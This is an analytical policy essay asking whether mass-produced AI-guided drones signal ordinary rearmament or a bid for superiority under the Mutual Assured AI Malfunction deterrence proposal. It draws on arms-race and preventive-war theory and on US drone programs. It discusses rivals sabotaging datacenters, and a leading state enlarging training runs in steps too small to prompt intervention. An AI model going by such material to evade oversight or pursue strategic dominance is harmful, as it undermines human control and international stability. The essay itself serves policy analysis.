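# Mass-produced AI drones: ordinary military competition or a bid for superiority?

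## The drones, the deterrence proposal and the question

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard, steered by a remote operator, onboard software or both. Armed forces have used large, expensive drones for decades, mostly for surveillance and sometimes to fire missiles. In the 2020s, the United States, Ukraine, Russia and China began building small armed drones in quantities closer to those of artillery shells than of aircraft, and leaving more of the flying and aiming to software.

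Over the same years, governments began to worry about another race, toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under a prominent proposal for keeping that race from ending in disaster, states would strengthen their armed forces with AI, including drones, and threaten to sabotage any rival whose AI work amounts to a bid for dominance. A state can safely do both only if its rivals can distinguish its drone program from such a bid. If they cannot, ordinary rearmament might provoke sabotage, or a state might disguise a real bid as rearmament.

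### Kinds of drone

The smallest of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which usually have four rotors and are flown by a pilot using live video from an onboard camera. Many are one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on their targets. Small one-way drones have a short range. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that all eleven models the US military tested at long distance that summer reached 15 kilometres. In a round earlier in the year, only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres. The Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, put the planned spending at $1 billion, or about $5,000 a drone or slightly less.

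The same money can buy much more range. The Hornet, a one-way drone that Ukraine uses against Russia, costs $5,000 and carries 5 kilograms of explosive over 200 kilometres, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon*. Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, fly more than a thousand kilometres and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Interceptors bring down enemy drones, and small quadcopters scout, correct artillery fire and carry supplies. "Drone wingmen", jet aircraft meant to fly beside crewed fighters, are at the top of the price range and cost millions of dollars each. In June 2026, the US Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first ones, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

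Military planners call a drone attritable if it is cheap enough that a commander can afford to lose it. The term covers drones with very different prices. A Hornet is cheap by any standard, while a wingman drone is cheap only compared with the fighter it accompanies. Replicator, the program the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field thousands of attritable drones, included drones of several sizes.

A rival therefore learns little from a production total alone. A hundred thousand drones with a range of 15 kilometres can threaten only the troops across the front line, unless someone first smuggles them closer to other targets. A far smaller number with a range of 1,000 kilometres could threaten airfields, command posts and perhaps missile bases.

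### From remote control to swarms

A drone's range is easier for an outsider to estimate than its autonomy, which has several levels. Under remote control, the pilot does everything, and a jammer that cuts the radio link usually saves the target. With terminal guidance, onboard software keeps the drone on a chosen target for the last part of its flight, even if the enemy jams the link. Neros, a Californian company, sells its 10-inch Archer AI drone with this feature. A person still chooses the target; in the company's description, which Terrill quotes, the drone flies itself "to an operator-selected target". At the next level, the software searches an area and picks out targets that fit a description, with no person confirming each one.

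A swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate with one another without a pilot for each, so they can divide targets among themselves and close gaps when defenders shoot some of them down. Several hundred drones launched together, each with its own pilot or fixed route, are a mass but not a swarm. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that can each hit a chosen target, which an army can have without any swarms.

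These steps lie mostly in software, so they are hard for a foreign intelligence service to detect. Two drones of the same model, one with terminal guidance and one without, may look identical in a photograph, and an update could move a whole stockpile up a step without any visible change at the factory. The Air Force has formally separated the hardware from the software for the wingmen. Two companies build the aircraft, and Novelly reported that six others will compete to develop the autonomy software. A rival can count the aircraft but will learn much less, and later, about what they can do on their own.

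### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the proposal that links drones and superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that sells data and software for AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

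Their argument starts from two ways one state's superintelligence could harm the others. The state might use it to dominate them, or it might lose control of it and endanger every state, including itself. Either way, rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could covertly degrade a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physically strike datacenters. A state that foresees this should not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in roughly this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build datacenters far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the datacenters.

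The proposal's weak point is its trigger, described in the abstract as a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and elsewhere as a "destabilizing" AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, refers to projects that states perceive as imminent threats to their survival. Each version depends on what a rival believes. A nuclear attack is obvious when it lands, but an AI project that is about to become decisive may look from outside much like one that is not. The central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is that deterrence depends on seeing what rivals are doing.

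A second criticism bears more directly on weapons. In *Refining MAIM*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, point out that the threatened response can extend to attacks on assets unrelated to AI. When it does, MAIM becomes partly a threat of punishment rather than purely deterrence by denial, which works by making the rival's attempt fail. They also call the gains at stake "notably amorphous", since these range from dominating everyone to avoiding destruction. A state that thinks in those terms has no obvious reason to limit its attacks to datacenters.

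### Drones in the proposal

Drones come up in two chapters of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in very different company. One is the chapter on competitiveness, which is about how states can grow stronger without making a bid for dominance. There Hendrycks and colleagues describe the role of drones as "more conventional". They urge states to secure their drone supply chains, and they recommend hotlines to prevent misunderstandings, with an eye to the danger of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can step in. A table near the front of the paper even lists the design of military drones as a "tame" problem, one with well-defined boundaries and criteria for success. (Supply chains appear in the table among the harder, "wicked" problems, and rightly. According to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*, most of the startups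 competing for $300 million in Pentagon contracts failed to produce a drone free of Chinese parts and materials.)

In the other chapter, on superweapons, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two tiers of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance altogether. Candidates for the first tier include "next-generation drones", a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and exotic devices that release an electromagnetic pulse. Candidates for the second include sensors that reveal submarines, AI that finds mobile missile launchers, and a missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while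 they still can, and they recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

The two chapters do not strictly contradict each other. "Next-generation" presumably refers to drones that far stronger AI would design or direct, which would exclude a $5,000 FPV drone with terminal guidance. But the authors give no range, number or degree of autonomy that separates one generation from the next. The tiers may also overlap. An AI that can locate mobile launchers needs sensors to find them and weapons to strike them, and long-range drones could plausibly serve as both.

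The passage on distinguishing destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, where a dividing line would naturally appear, deals with datacenters and contains no test for a weapons program. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to find out, through inspections and other means, whether a rival's datacenter houses a dangerous project or merely runs everyday AI services, and to spare it in the second case. They do acknowledge that thresholds are unsettled, listing both defining escalation thresholds and signaling intent among the wicked problems.

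A supporter of MAIM could answer that it needs no such test, because the threat applies to AI projects and a drone factory is not one. That is a fair reading of the text, but it works only as long as rivals can judge a datacenter by what is in it. When they cannot see inside, they will look for other evidence of its owners' intentions, and a growing arsenal of AI-guided weapons is some of the easiest to find.

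### The authors' interests

Two of the three authors had business interests in the military strength they recommended. Schmidt founded Perennial Autonomy in 2023, according to Terrill. In 2026 the company came first in the long-distance part of the Pentagon's tests and received an order for 8,000 drones. Earlier that year it had won a separate $500 million contract for counter-drone systems. That is a three-year, indefinite-quantity contract, according to the company's announcement in UAS Magazine, *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*, so the sum is a ceiling on orders, not a guaranteed payment.

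Schmidt was also chief executive of another drone company, Swift Beat, when he signed a memorandum with Ukraine's defense minister in July 2025, four months after the paper. According to *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025), a notice on the Ukrainian president's website, Ukraine was to receive hundreds of thousands of drones that year at cost. That price is evidence against a simple profit motive, at least in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media reported that Swift Beat belongs to an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt. The press covered the business, known for a time as White Stork, in 2024, so his interest in it predates the paper.

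Wang's interest lay in military software. On March 5, 2025, the week the paper appeared, Scale AI announced a prime contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon program that uses AI to plan operations. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which face China and Russia. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) opens with the claim that the first nation to fully incorporate AI into military decision-making will shape the history of the century. People don't usually describe conventional competition in those terms. Wang has since become chief AI officer of Meta (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026). Hendrycks has a more distant link to Scale AI. His center collaborated with the company on a test of honesty in AI models and presented it alongside the strategy paper in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

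The paper's front matter, acknowledgements and appendix do not mention these interests. An interest does not make an argument wrong, and Schmidt's experience with drones in Ukraine is a reason to listen to him on the subject. But MAIM depends on what rivals believe, and Russia has noticed Schmidt's ownership. In June 2026 Lenta.ru, in *Владельцем выпускающей БПЛА Hornet для атак на Россию фирмы оказался экс-глава Google*, reported that Rodion Miroshnik, an ambassador-at-large of the Russian Foreign Ministry, had publicly drawn attention to Schmidt as the owner of the firm that makes the Hornet. Moscow will give less weight to an assurance from Schmidt that drones are conventional while his firm's drones are hitting Russian targets.

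### Three readings of the same factory

A government that learns a rival has doubled its output of AI-guided drones might conclude that this is ordinary competition. On this view, which the competitiveness chapter takes, the rival is replacing shells and crewed aircraft with something cheaper, and the sensible response is to build drones and defenses of one's own.

Or the government might decide that the buildup makes war more likely without giving anyone a prospect of victory. This reading covers two dangers, either of which can exist without the other. Arms-race instability is pressure on each side to build more because the other is building. Crisis instability is pressure in a crisis to strike first, or to respond before there is time to check what has happened. Two states could stockpile short-range interceptors for years, at great expense, without either gaining anything by shooting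 first. A few hundred long-range drones able to reach missile launchers might start no arms race and still make a crisis much worse. Their owner would have a reason to use them before the launchers scatter. The other side would fear for its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it expects to survive an attack and use in reply, and would have to guess what the approaching drones were for. A hotline might help in such a crisis, but it would do very little about the interceptor stockpiles.

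The third reading is a bid for decisive superiority, meaning a military lead so large that rivals can no longer protect their vital interests. In the extreme case, they can't because their nuclear deterrent no longer works. This definition covers both tiers in the superweapons chapter, since a state that others can subdue can't protect its vital interests even if its missiles still work. The "next-generation drones" on the first-tier list would therefore count, whether or not their owner had also built a superintelligence.

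A government has reasons to negotiate under the second reading and to hurry under the third. If the expected loss is severe enough, a modest probability that the third is correct is enough for it to act, though it will then quite often be wrong.

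## What theories of arms races and preventive war predict

Political scientists' theories about how states react to one another's weapons predate cheap drones, and they lead to different expectations about them. Some explain why a buildup makes rivals arm in turn, or strike first in a crisis. Others explain why a rival might attack to stop a buildup before it is complete.

### The security dilemma

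Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. This problem is called the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account of when the dilemma is severe, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but the same fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. British leaders clearly saw the threat that a superior German fleet would pose to them, but often overlooked that their own fleet already threatened Germany.

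Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on two variables. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage, which he divides into two questions. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. This matters most for arms races, because if defense is cheaper, each state can answer a buildup with a smaller one, and the race dies down. The other is whether, given the forces both sides already have, a state gains by striking first. This matters most in a crisis.

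The second variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state content with what it has can buy defensive weapons without alarming others, and its neighbors get some warning when a less contented state buys offensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction was hopeless because it depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis is less pessimistic. A fortress cannot be used to invade another country, and a short-range aircraft can cover an advance but is more useful for defense than a long-range one. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

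The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 came close to this, mainly because its leaders believed that attack had the advantage. Jervis thinks conditions have been milder for most of history because defense has usually been easier, even though the weapons looked alike. In those milder conditions, states learn little about a rival's intentions from the kind of weapons it buys, but they learn something from how much it spends.

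### Where drones fit

A drone's range only partly shows whether it favours attack or defence. A drone that flies 15 kilometres is mainly useful for holding a front, but it can also protect advancing troops, as can an interceptor. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive.

The range test can fail when drones are launched from near their targets. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled close to them. Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, quotes a Washington Post column in which Max Boot asked what would prevent China from doing the same to American bases, or Pakistan to Indian ones. Hiding a short-range drone in a truck extends its reach in a surprise attack to wherever the truck can drive, so the drone's listed range is only a minimum.

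Software updates, which outsiders can't see, blur the distinction further. Greater autonomy does not clearly favor offense or defense. *Swords and Shields*, an article on autonomy and the offense-defense balance, notes that militaries are developing swarms to overwhelm air and missile defenses, but the same technology can improve those defenses.

Whether drones favor attack or defense depends on the target. A cheap drone that destroys a tank crossing open ground helps the defender. The same drone helps the attacker if it destroys a bomber parked on a runway, and the threat of such a strike gives the bomber's owner a reason to use the aircraft early. Jervis warns against quick verdicts. After the 1973 war, analysts thought that $20,000 missiles had restored the advantage of defense over half-million-dollar tanks, but closer study cast doubt on that, and Jervis declined to judge.

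Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive." When two states deter each other by threatening retaliation, a weapon that protects cities or destroys the other side's missiles is threatening, almost regardless of why its owner wants it. Jervis's example is anti-submarine forces, which the United States wanted to keep sea lanes open in a long European war but which could also endanger Soviet missile submarines. Long-range drones bought to hunt mobile air defenses could raise the same problem if they can also hunt mobile nuclear launchers.

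### What happens when both sides build more

Writers on offense and defense have usually treated the balance between them as a fixed property of an era's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to it when both sides simply have more forces. In their simplest model of an invasion, a defender guards ten points along a front without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker masses at a few points, and needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through there. Neither side benefits from putting more than one unit of force at a single point.

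With one unit on each side, their formula gives 0.8 of a unit breaking through. This rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four. With five, nothing breaks through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can bring no more than one unit to any point. Adding forces to both sides helps the attacker exploit gaps until the defender has enough to close them.

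That later turn toward defense happens only if the defender can cover everything. Missile defense probably fails this condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, so doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Interceptors would also get in one another's way if a defender tried to fill the sky with them.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's drone example, a large number of attacking drones tries to get close to a target, perhaps an aircraft carrier group, and the defender relies mainly on its own swarm. Full coverage is easier to imagine here because defending drones could hover, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the eventual shift toward defense "plausible but far from certain". Their caution seems right for interceptors that destroy themselves on the first drone they hit. These are more like missiles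 than hovering guards, so adding more drones on both sides could keep helping the attacker for a long time. The example is less relevant if guns do most of the defending.

Numbers can count for even more when only one side grows. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the "mass effect" of cheap drones partly with Lanchester's laws, equations for how two forces wear each other down. Under the square law, which assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so twice as many drones can match opponents that are individually four times as effective. A state that sees a rival double its output therefore has good reason to respond quickly, even if it expects defense to prevail eventually.

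An advantage for attack may also do less harm than Jervis feared. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense is much stronger, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shifts toward attack, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

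### Why a rival might attack early

War destroys things of value, so two states that agree about who would probably win should both prefer a settlement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) starts from a model in which states A and B dispute territory worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and will settle for that much. That leaves B with 1 − p(1 − d). B could expect only (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting, which is less by d, the damage that a settlement avoids.

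A shift in power can give B a reason to attack. For illustration, let p be 0.5 and d be 0.2. A settles for 0.4 and B keeps 0.6, while fighting would bring B 0.4. Then B learns that a new weapon will soon raise A's chance of winning to 0.9. With the weapon, A can demand 0.72, leaving B with 0.28, less than the 0.4 B could expect from fighting today. A may sincerely promise not to press its advantage, but nobody can enforce the promise. If B cares enough about the years after the shift, it attacks now. If the weapon raised A's chance only to 0.55, B would keep 0.56 and have no reason to fight.

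Fearon described this as a commitment problem in 1995. Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars that start from first-strike advantages and wars over territory that would make its new owner stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same mechanism when they warn about rivals acting "before their window closes". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state nearing superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more worrying than disagreement about who is stronger.

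Cheap drones alone don't create that problem. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, distinguishes three meanings of "offensive advantage." If attacking merely costs less than defending, fewer settlements are acceptable to both sides, but they can still reach one that holds. If the technology makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, cautious states may fight less. The dangerous case is when a state is more likely to win by attacking than by defending. A $5,000 drone fits the first description, while a plan to destroy a rival's bombers on the ground with smuggled drones fits the third.

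Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. A drone race could make deterrence that expensive if defenders had to keep spending far more than attackers.

### When the program is hidden

A large shift in power usually comes from a state's decision to build something, and a rival may be able to discourage that decision. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that if the rival could see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war would deter the investment and peace would hold. A state that can build in secret may hope to finish the weapon before its rivals can respond. Its rivals know this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that a program exists. Such a strike can be a mistake, as when the United States invaded Iraq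 in 2003 over weapons programs that Iraq had already given up.

So openness about a program can keep the peace, but a rival that learns a state's aims may still go to war. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain went to war after it became more certain of Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to satisfy them. Inspectors could establish what a datacenter's owner is building without reassuring a rival about the owner's purposes.

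Rivals also have choices short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models states that are unsure whether their interests conflict. It finds that limited containment can reduce a rising state's incentive to fake good intentions. The rising state's cooperation then becomes better evidence of what it wants, and the declining state can refrain from preventive war even when the shift in power is large.

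### A worked example

A crude rule combines these arguments. A rival acts against a program if the program's chance of success, multiplied by the resulting shift in power, exceeds what the rival would lose by acting. All the figures that follow are illustrative and use the same scale, on which 1 is the loss of everything the rival values.

Suppose a drone program has a 0.9 chance of success and would shift power by 0.05, for an expected shift of 0.045. A superintelligence project has only a 0.2 chance of success but would shift power by 0.6, for an expected shift of 0.12. Suppose also that an attacker would lose 0.3 from war and 0.05 from covert sabotage, including the risk of exposure and retaliation. Neither program's expected shift is large enough to justify war. The superintelligence project's is large enough to justify sabotage, while the drone program's falls short by only 0.005.

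| Program and assumption | Expected gain from acting | Sabotage (0.05)? | War (0.3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, starting figures | 0.045 | No | No |
| Drones, shift of 0.06 | 0.054 | Yes | No |
| Drones, sabotage stops dispersed production 30% of the time | 0.0135 | No | – |
| Drones thought able to destroy mobile launchers, shift of 0.4 | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence, starting figures | 0.12 | Yes | No |
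| Superintelligence, sabotage works 70% of the time | 0.084 | Yes | – |
| The same, but success brings only a delay worth half as much | 0.042 | No | – |

A rival may think the drones are probably ordinary but see some chance that they belong to a bid for dominance with the full shift of 0.6. With the starting figures, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify sabotage.

That result assumes that sabotage always works, which is least likely for drones because an industry spread over hundreds of workshops has no single place to hit. If sabotage had a 30% chance of stopping the industry, it would make sense only once the rival's suspicion reached about 25%. On these numbers, dispersed production protects a drone program better than any plausible assurance about its purpose. But a rival alarmed by the drones may sabotage a datacenter instead, which is easier to find and damage.

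The rival also takes a serious risk for very little if its attack delays the superintelligence project by only a few months and it can't use that time to catch up or negotiate. But it has more reason to attack as the project advances. With a shift of 0.6 and sabotage that works, the rival gains from sabotage once the project's chance of success passes about 8%, and from war once it passes 50%.

The row in which drones justify war depends on the belief that they could overcome nuclear deterrence, which might well be wrong. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments for and against MAIM by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes an argument for doubting that even superintelligence could do so. Miniature drones that jammed missile launch mechanisms with small explosions would be unlikely to disable every missile, and dozens of warheads might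 survive for retaliation. The drones' owner would have gained much less than a monopoly on power, though a frightened rival might not count on its warheads surviving.

The rule also leaves out the most ordinary response, building the same thing. A state that matches its rival's drones reduces the shift in power without attacking. Matching a superintelligence may be much harder, especially if the leading state's AI is speeding up further AI research.

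### The dispute over MAIM's trigger

MAIM is less precise than a rule with exact numbers suggests. Critics object that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Even the most obvious candidate for a red line, automating AI research to the point where each advance speeds up the next, would be reached gradually. Delaney notes that the leading state could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to prompt its rivals to intervene.

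Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Delaney also replies that rivals can reveal their limits as they go. They would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse. Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow American AI development by six months or more, based on multiplying estimates of 70%, 60% and 60% for the steps in the argument.

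The NATO comparison addresses only half of the objection. Russia may not know how NATO will respond, but both sides can see the aircraft and the border. In an AI race, the state making the threat may not know whether its rival's project is dangerous. If it might attack a harmless project by mistake, the rival gains less by keeping its projects harmless, so the threat deters less.

Starting small also has a drawback, because a state loses little by its first acts and, in the worked example, needs very little suspicion to justify them. A state that uses minor cyberattacks to show what it won't tolerate may end up attacking a supplier of drone software. The victim would then have to work out whether the attack was a warning about superintelligence or preparation for an ordinary war.

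### What to look for

All of these theories are compatible with a drone race, so rising production on several sides does little to show which is right. Strikes on drone factories by states already at war also reveal little, since armies have long bombed arms factories. The differences should appear in how states react in peacetime and which drones they react to.

If the security dilemma is the main cause of the buildup, rivals will mostly copy the drones and buy defenses against them. They will worry more about drones that can reach airfields and missile bases than about larger numbers of short-range ones. Each response will be smaller than the last if defense has the advantage. If attack has the advantage, states will disperse their aircraft, keep forces on higher alert and plan to launch early in a crisis. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, the number of attacking drones that get through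 should first rise as both sides add more, and fall later only if defenders manage to cover their targets.

The theory of preventive war instead predicts that a rival that fears a decisive shift in power should act before the weapon is ready, because afterwards it is too late. Its officials would warn that the time to act was running out and that their nuclear forces might not survive, as some Soviet officers did about American precision weapons. They would not see matching the program as a solution. If Debs and Monteiro are right, hidden programs should draw more sabotage than visible ones, and some of the targets should turn out to be innocent.

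MAIM's defenders should expect small attacks on AI projects, followed by warnings, talks and slower development. Its critics should expect AI projects to grow step by step without any rival finding the right point to intervene.

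## What the United States set out to build and has delivered

The American drone program looks much larger to a foreign government that relies on speeches and budget requests than to one that counts the drones delivered to troops.

### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, told an industry conference that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable drones within 18 to 24 months, at sea as well as in the air. She called the effort Replicator. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an inside account published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, explain that the program was meant to deter China, whose armed forces were modernizing quickly, and to show the Pentagon's own offices that they could buy new technology in quantity without taking a decade.

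The second purpose explains some features that might puzzle a foreign analyst. Hicks kept the announcement from much of the defense establishment so that nobody could weaken it beforehand. She also made it before anyone had chosen which drones to buy, so for the first few months no spy could have found out what Replicator consisted of.

Hicks approved the first group of drones in December 2023, and troops received some of them the following May. The program was to cost about $1 billion over two years, which is small by Pentagon standards. She approved a second group in the summer of 2024. It included low-cost long-range strike weapons and small drones for infantry companies, but its main emphasis was the software that thousands of drones need to operate as a swarm: communications that keep working under jamming, command and control, and programs that let different kinds of drones work together.

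By June 2025, two months before the deadline, "hundreds" of Replicator drones had reached the troops and thousands more were on contract. Hicks and Sherman attribute these figures to a former official of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the work. Both had left office that January, when Hicks still considered the program on track, and they don't claim to know whether it met its goal. They note that Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025.

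*DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* gives the critics' account in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy. The article cites a Congressional Research Service finding that hundreds of drones, not thousands, had materialized by August 2025. The critics and the insiders roughly agree on the number but disagree about the reasons. Citing Wall Street Journal reporting, the article describes drones that were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, including some that were unfinished or only a concept when the Pentagon selected them. Hicks's team had judged the technology mature enough to deliver within two years.

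The magazine also contrasts the Switchblade 600, a Replicator drone that costs well over $100,000, with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. That comparison is a little unfair, since the Switchblade flies farther and carries a much larger warhead than the cheapest FPV drones. The software trouble seems more serious, because Replicator needed programs that could command large numbers of different drones to become a swarm program, and the Pentagon struggled to buy them. It paused a contract with one supplier, L3Harris, after a software glitch led to a collision between drone boats off California.

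In the fall of 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit transferred Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organization that was part of Special Operations Command. In *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 hearing, Senate Armed Services Committee chairman Roger Wicker said the group would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats, while a separate program bought small FPV drones.

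### Publicity and secrecy

Officials meant Replicator to influence China before the program produced any drones. Hicks's team drafted the press release and answers to likely questions at the start of planning, a method they borrowed from Amazon. This let them work with intelligence experts on the wording that would best serve American purposes with the PLA and allies. They decided to publicize the program's intent and timetable, which they thought would deter China, and to reveal details only when a review of the risks supported it.

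The Pentagon took care to keep details of Replicator secret. A separate Pentagon office wrote classification rules for the program, and officials checked companies' defenses against hackers before naming them in public. The published budget was also deliberately vague, because identifying the budget lines would have revealed which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying first. Congress acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator in 2024, a figure Hicks and Sherman describe as smaller than the true total.

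This secrecy makes sense as deterrence. A Chinese planner who doesn't know which drones to expect has to prepare for several kinds, and may lose confidence in an invasion plan. But secrecy also removes information that could reassure, since outsiders can't estimate the range of an unnamed model. Rivals knew that Replicator existed but not what it could do, so it was partly hidden in the sense that worried Debs and Monteiro.

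The timetable also created a problem, because after August 2025 a rival could conclude either that the Americans had bluffed or that they had succeeded and classified the result. That December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, called Replicator "very much alive" and mentioned live exercises in secure places, which did little to settle the question. Chinese state television had devoted a program to Replicator within days of the announcement.

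### Hellscape

In June 2024, Paparo told the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin that his command planned to use these drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China tried to invade Taiwan. Drones in the air, on the water and under it would attack the invasion fleet for about a month, giving other American forces more time. Hicks and Sherman cite the interview as a statement of what attritable drones could do for US strategy.

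Hellscape is a plan for deterrence by denial, meant to convince Chinese leaders that they would never get enough troops ashore. It threatens nothing as long as the Chinese fleet stays in port, which should make it one of the less provocative ways to defend Taiwan.

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so small FPV drones could attack landing craft only near the beaches, and only if they were already stored in Taiwan or on nearby boats. The plan would therefore rely mostly on longer-range one-way drones and unmanned vessels.

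It would also need a lot of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the invasion fleet has 300 important ships, disabling each one takes four hits, and one drone in ten gets through. Stopping the whole fleet would then take 12,000 drones. If one in five gets through, the number falls to 6,000, and stopping half the fleet might be enough. Replicator's goal of multiple thousands of drones, spread over several types, was therefore a plausible start, but the hundreds delivered by mid-2025 fell far short.

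China would try to jam the drones' radio links, so many of them would have to find ships and divide up targets on their own. Hellscape therefore requires the kind of autonomy that is hardest to see from abroad. The drones would also have to be near the strait before the fighting began, because resupplying Taiwan under attack would be very difficult. Sending them in peacetime would be provocative, and rushing them there in a crisis might even persuade Chinese commanders to attack before they arrived.

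Drones that can cross the strait can be used for offense as well as defense. A drone that can cross it to hit a ship can also hit the port where the ship is loading, or a nearby airfield. American officers may intend only to stop an invasion, but Chinese officers will notice that the drones can reach the mainland.

### The Drone Dominance purchases

Replicator was meant to buy thousands of drones, and the next program was meant to buy hundreds of thousands, most of them much smaller. President Trump signed an order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance" in June 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed it with a memorandum in July. That summer's budget law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, according to Wicker, including just over $1 billion for FPV drones.

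The immediate problem was the price of small drones. Owen West, who advised Hegseth on the program, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a kind that adversaries bought for about $500. The Pentagon decided to hold four competitions, buy from the winners each time, and use the promise of large orders to bring prices down.

Officials have given different totals for these purchases. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) reported a plan to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The first competition would yield 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, and by the fourth the Pentagon would order 150,000 at $2,300 each. Ten weeks later, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz's (2026) prepared testimony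 to the Senate, gave a lower target of more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, for $1.1 billion. Wicker nevertheless told the March hearing that he expected 300,000 by the following year.

Dividing the budget by the number of drones implies an average price of about $2,900 under the December plan and up to $5,500 under the February testimony, depending on how far the total exceeds 200,000. The budget hardly changed, so the simplest explanation for the different totals is that the Pentagon could afford 340,000 drones if prices fell as fast as it hoped, while 200,000 was a minimum it felt able to promise. Wicker's 300,000 looks like the December figure rounded down. West and Metz didn't explain the change, and some of the money may go to things other than drones.

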